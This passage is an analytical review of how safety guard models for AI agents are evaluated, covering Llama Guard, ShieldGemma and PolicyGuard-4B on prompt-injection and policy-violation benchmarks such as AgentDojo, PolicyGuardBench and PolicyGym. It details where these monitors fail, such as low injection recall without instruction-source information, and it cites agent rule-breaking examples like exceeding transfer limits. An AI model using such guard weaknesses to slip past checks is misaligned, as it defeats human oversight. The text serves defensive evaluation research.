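Their category for harmful advice is also broader than the MLCommons category it extends, and Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of only about 0.20 on their version. They attribute the low score to the category's definition, because models of every size and type fail in the same way. But the small classifiers learned from Llama Guard's labels, so they may have learned its weakness in this category.

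### Comparing with a caveat

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai warns that its results for FlowJudge and GLIDER on function calls "are not absolute judgements on these judge models". The caveat suits the study's aim, which was to answer a deployment question by testing whether the judges, as released, could handle an unfamiliar task.

However, the post's opening summary claims more broadly that the task is still hard for customizable judges and that this is a gap in the field. Mozilla.ai tested only two such judges, both fine-tuned from the same small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The caveat discourages readers from judging those two models harshly but doesn't qualify the broader claim, which has weaker evidence. A more useful caveat would have named a conclusion the results don't support, such as that a judge trained on function calls would also fail.

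### Ignoring what the guard was built for

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies guards that check an agent's action before the agent carries it out. The theory starts from the information $I$ that a guard receives. For a chosen miss rate $\beta$, it defines

$$\operatorname{roc}_I(\beta)$$

as the lowest false-positive rate that any decision rule can achieve using $I$ while missing at most a share $\beta$ of violations. No choice of threshold or combination of models can do better with the same information, provided that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent does next.

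Nothing in this definition refers to a guard's training or taxonomy. Ray concludes that a guard is only as good as its ability to separate the violations a user cares about from harmless actions, "whatever it was built for". Llama Guard 3 8B serves as an example:

| Test set | Violations flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hand-picked agent actions | 85% | 9% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections | 54% | 10% |

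The false-positive rates are almost equal, so a stricter threshold probably doesn't explain the 31-point drop in recall. Ray attributes the drop to Meta having built the guard around a taxonomy of content harms that transfers only partly to agents. A guard's purpose helps predict whether it will do well on the next test, though it doesn't change how many injections the guard catches.

The 54% is also less informative about injections than it looks. Llama Guard caught 19 of AgentDojo's 35 violations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 70%. The guard read only the instruction that an attacker wanted the agent to follow, without the tool output that contained it. The 97 harmless items were instructions from users. An instruction counts as a violation if an attacker wrote it, which the wording doesn't always reveal.

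Another of Ray's experiments shows how much this missing information can matter. It uses pairs of items with the same action and instruction that differ only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted tool. Without the source, no model could do better than chance. With it, a seven-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs, while a half-billion-parameter model never told them apart. Llama Guard wasn't part of this experiment, but its recall on injections might be higher if its input included the source of each instruction.

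#### Guards in front of a working agent

Even good separation on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee good results in use. Ray let several general models block a working agent's tool calls. With a three-billion-parameter model as the guard, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. But the guard blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a smaller paired experiment, the same guard prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present, because blocking an action changed what the agent did next.

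Gemma 2 9B separated the fixed items better than this small model on banking tasks (AUC of 0.92 against 0.73) and Slack tasks (0.84 against 0.44), although each set had fewer than ten attacks. But it didn't significantly reduce attacks on either kind of task at any of the three thresholds tried. Those thresholds were high, so it blocked far fewer calls. How well a guard protects an agent therefore depends on its threshold as well as its AUC.

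### Which position fits which question

Ray's position fits the deployment question best. Developers who want to stop injections have no reason to excuse a guard's poor performance because Meta built it for another task. If they can tolerate missing 5% of attacks and blocking 10% of harmless actions, a guard that misses 46% of attacks at the same false-positive rate is not good enough. Mozilla.ai's caveat is compatible with this, since a guard can be unsuitable for one job without being bad overall.

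An off-the-shelf score mixes the effect of a method with the effects of taxonomy and training data, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues' caution is warranted when comparing methods. Ray's theory doesn't remove this problem, because it describes how well a guard's existing scores separate two classes, and fine-tuning produces new scores. In the ThinkGuard study, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails labels raised its F1 on BeaverTails by 19 points. Still, refusing to compare at all is too strict if a team can do matched fine-tuning, which removes most of the difficulty.

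### Conclusions in order of strength

A low score for a repurposed guard can lead authors to any of these conclusions, listed from weakest to strongest:

| Conclusion | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This guard, as configured, misses these items | Reliable labels, and a record of the model version, prompt, threshold and raw outputs |
| This guard, as shipped, does not cover this risk | The native interface and default threshold, a reproduced score on the native task, a false-positive rate, and test items from several sources |
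| Guards in general cannot do the task | Many families of guards, including those that accept a written policy, and failure even after fine-tuning |
| The new method is better | A baseline with matched fine-tuning, equal false-positive rates, and a paired test on enough items |

The last conclusion doesn't depend on the one above it. A new method can outperform existing guards that can do the task. If every released guard fails, the new method may still be no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

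Authors often generalize too quickly from one or a few guards to all guards. According to Wu and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and PolyGuard accept risk categories defined by the user, while Llama Guard and ShieldGemma don't. (Developers can rewrite Llama Guard's list of categories, but Meta didn't train it on other lists.) A paper that tests only Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on a new kind of rule therefore leaves out some of the guards most likely to succeed.

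### An example: PolicyGuardBench

*Towards Policy-Compliant Agents* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for detecting when an AI web agent breaks a written rule. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step, and another forbids submitting a form with mandatory fields empty. Breaking such rules may cause no harm that a content guard would recognise.

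The benchmark pairs 733 trajectories with 2,195 policies, most of them drafted by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues selected 59,997 pairs from more than 314,000 possible ones, and 42.4% of the selected pairs are violations. People labelled a sample, a language model labelled the rest using that sample as a guide, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. The test set has 12,000 pairs.

The researchers used the training pairs to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model, into a guard called PolicyGuard-4B. The results below include recall and false-positive rates worked out from the reported accuracy and F1:

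| System | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 42.6% | 59.6 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 57.5% | 0.2 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.4% | 59.5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 57.4% | 33.2 | 25% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.6% | 34.7 | 28% | 26% |
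| ShieldGemma 27B | 55.6% | 18.3 | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.0% | 53.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 87.7 | 87% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 88.8 | 89% | 8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 87.6 | 82% | 4% |
| Flag everything | 42.4% | 59.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Flag nothing | 57.6% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Three of the four Llama Guards flagged almost every trajectory, and Llama Guard 2 flagged almost none. Those three have a higher F1 than Qwen3-4B-Instruct, even though Qwen can distinguish violations from compliant behaviour and they cannot. ShieldGemma barely separates violations from compliant behaviour at any size.

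#### How the guards were prompted

Wen and colleagues don't give the template or policy text they used for the guards. About ShieldGemma, they say only that it adds a classification head, but its developers don't compute its score that way. Readers therefore can't tell whether the guards' input included the rule they were supposed to enforce, or whether the rule was in the part of the input meant for a policy.

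The paper's background section reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often classify clear violations as safe, but its results imply that both flagged nearly every violation. An error in converting "safe" and "unsafe" to the benchmark's labels could explain the contradiction, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

There is some evidence that the problem isn't specific to one team's code. UniGuard (Pham et al.) reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 59.5 on the same benchmark but only 7.3 on ATBench, where flagging everything would have scored about 66. Llama Guard 3 may flag everything when its input includes a list of rules, or both teams may have used a similar format.

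AgentDoG and DynaGuard score about 60 in the same comparison, as would a detector that flagged everything. These guards were trained on trajectories and on written policies, so their scores are not evidence of partial success at the task.

Prompts probably matter for general models too. Wen and colleagues report an F1 of 86.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, while Pham and colleagues report 63.0 for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model is unlikely to be 24 points worse at following written rules.

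#### The conclusions that survive

The results support only a weak conclusion about each guard. As Wen and colleagues configured them, the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models were almost useless for finding policy violations. Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught nearly all the violations but failed because they also flagged everything else, so it would be wrong to say that they miss violations.

These guards, as shipped, probably don't cover this risk. The best evidence is their documentation, which lists no category for skipping a confirmation step. The scores add little to that evidence without the prompts, and a developer would still need to test each guard with its native template and default threshold.

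Wen and colleagues go further and conclude that current guardrail methods fail to generalise to policy violations. Their guard baselines come from only two families, both trained to detect harmful content, and none accepts a policy the way gpt-oss-safeguard does. They also describe safety and policy compliance as "orthogonal", meaning ability at one is unrelated to ability at the other, but guards that give nearly every item the same answer can't show how the two abilities are related.

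PolicyGuard-4B's F1 is 28 points above both the best Llama Guard's and the score from flagging everything, so the guard baselines add no information. The more useful comparison is with its own base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which it beats by 34 points. That gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning on labels and is good evidence that the training data are useful. Wen and colleagues didn't fine-tune Llama Guard on the same pairs, so it is unclear whether Llama Guard would have done as well with that training.

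Some of the gain could come from overlap between the training and test data, since all 59,997 pairs come from 733 trajectories and the same trajectories may appear in both. The effect is probably small, because when Wen and colleagues left one of the five types of website out of training, accuracy on it was only about 2.5 points lower on average than on the others.

PolicyGuard-4B doesn't consistently outperform larger general models. Llama 3.3 70B beats it on both accuracy and F1, and Gemma 3 12B has a slightly higher F1. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) later tested Qwen3-14B, a general model with no training on the task, on the same benchmark. Its accuracy was 90.6% and its F1 was 89.1, both above PolicyGuard-4B's published scores. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Qwen3-14B is more than three times as large and the team used feedback from evaluations to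 adapt its set-up to outside benchmarks.

Differences this small may not mean much, because a language model assigned most of the benchmark's labels and some are probably wrong. Shang and colleagues also found that some pairs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. Qwen3-14B was 96.6% accurate on the pairs that do, which they selected after the fact.

The reported results support the more modest claim that PolicyGuard-4B is about as accurate as much larger models and runs faster. It takes 22.5 milliseconds per item, compared with 51.3 for Gemma 3 12B and 305 for Llama 3.3 70B.

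#### PolicyGuard as a repurposed guard

Shang and colleagues also used PolicyGuard-4B as a baseline on their own benchmark, PolicyGym, which tests single tool calls instead of whole web trajectories. In every violation, the agent uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as transferring more money than the limit.

PolicyGuard-4B flagged 66% of the violating calls and 2.4% of the compliant ones. When the guards could block calls, violations got past PolicyGuard-4B in 32.5% of the harmful episodes and past untrained Qwen3-14B with a carefully designed prompt in 19.6%. The two blocked similar shares of harmless episodes (2.8% and 3.6%), so a difference in strictness probably explains only part of the gap.

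This result is useful to a developer choosing between the two models for checking tool calls. It is weak evidence against PolicyGuard's training method, because Wen and colleagues trained PolicyGuard-4B on browser actions such as clicks and scrolls. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on their own tool calls, which reduced the share of harmful episodes with a successful violation to 8.2%, but they didn't fine-tune PolicyGuard-4B on them.
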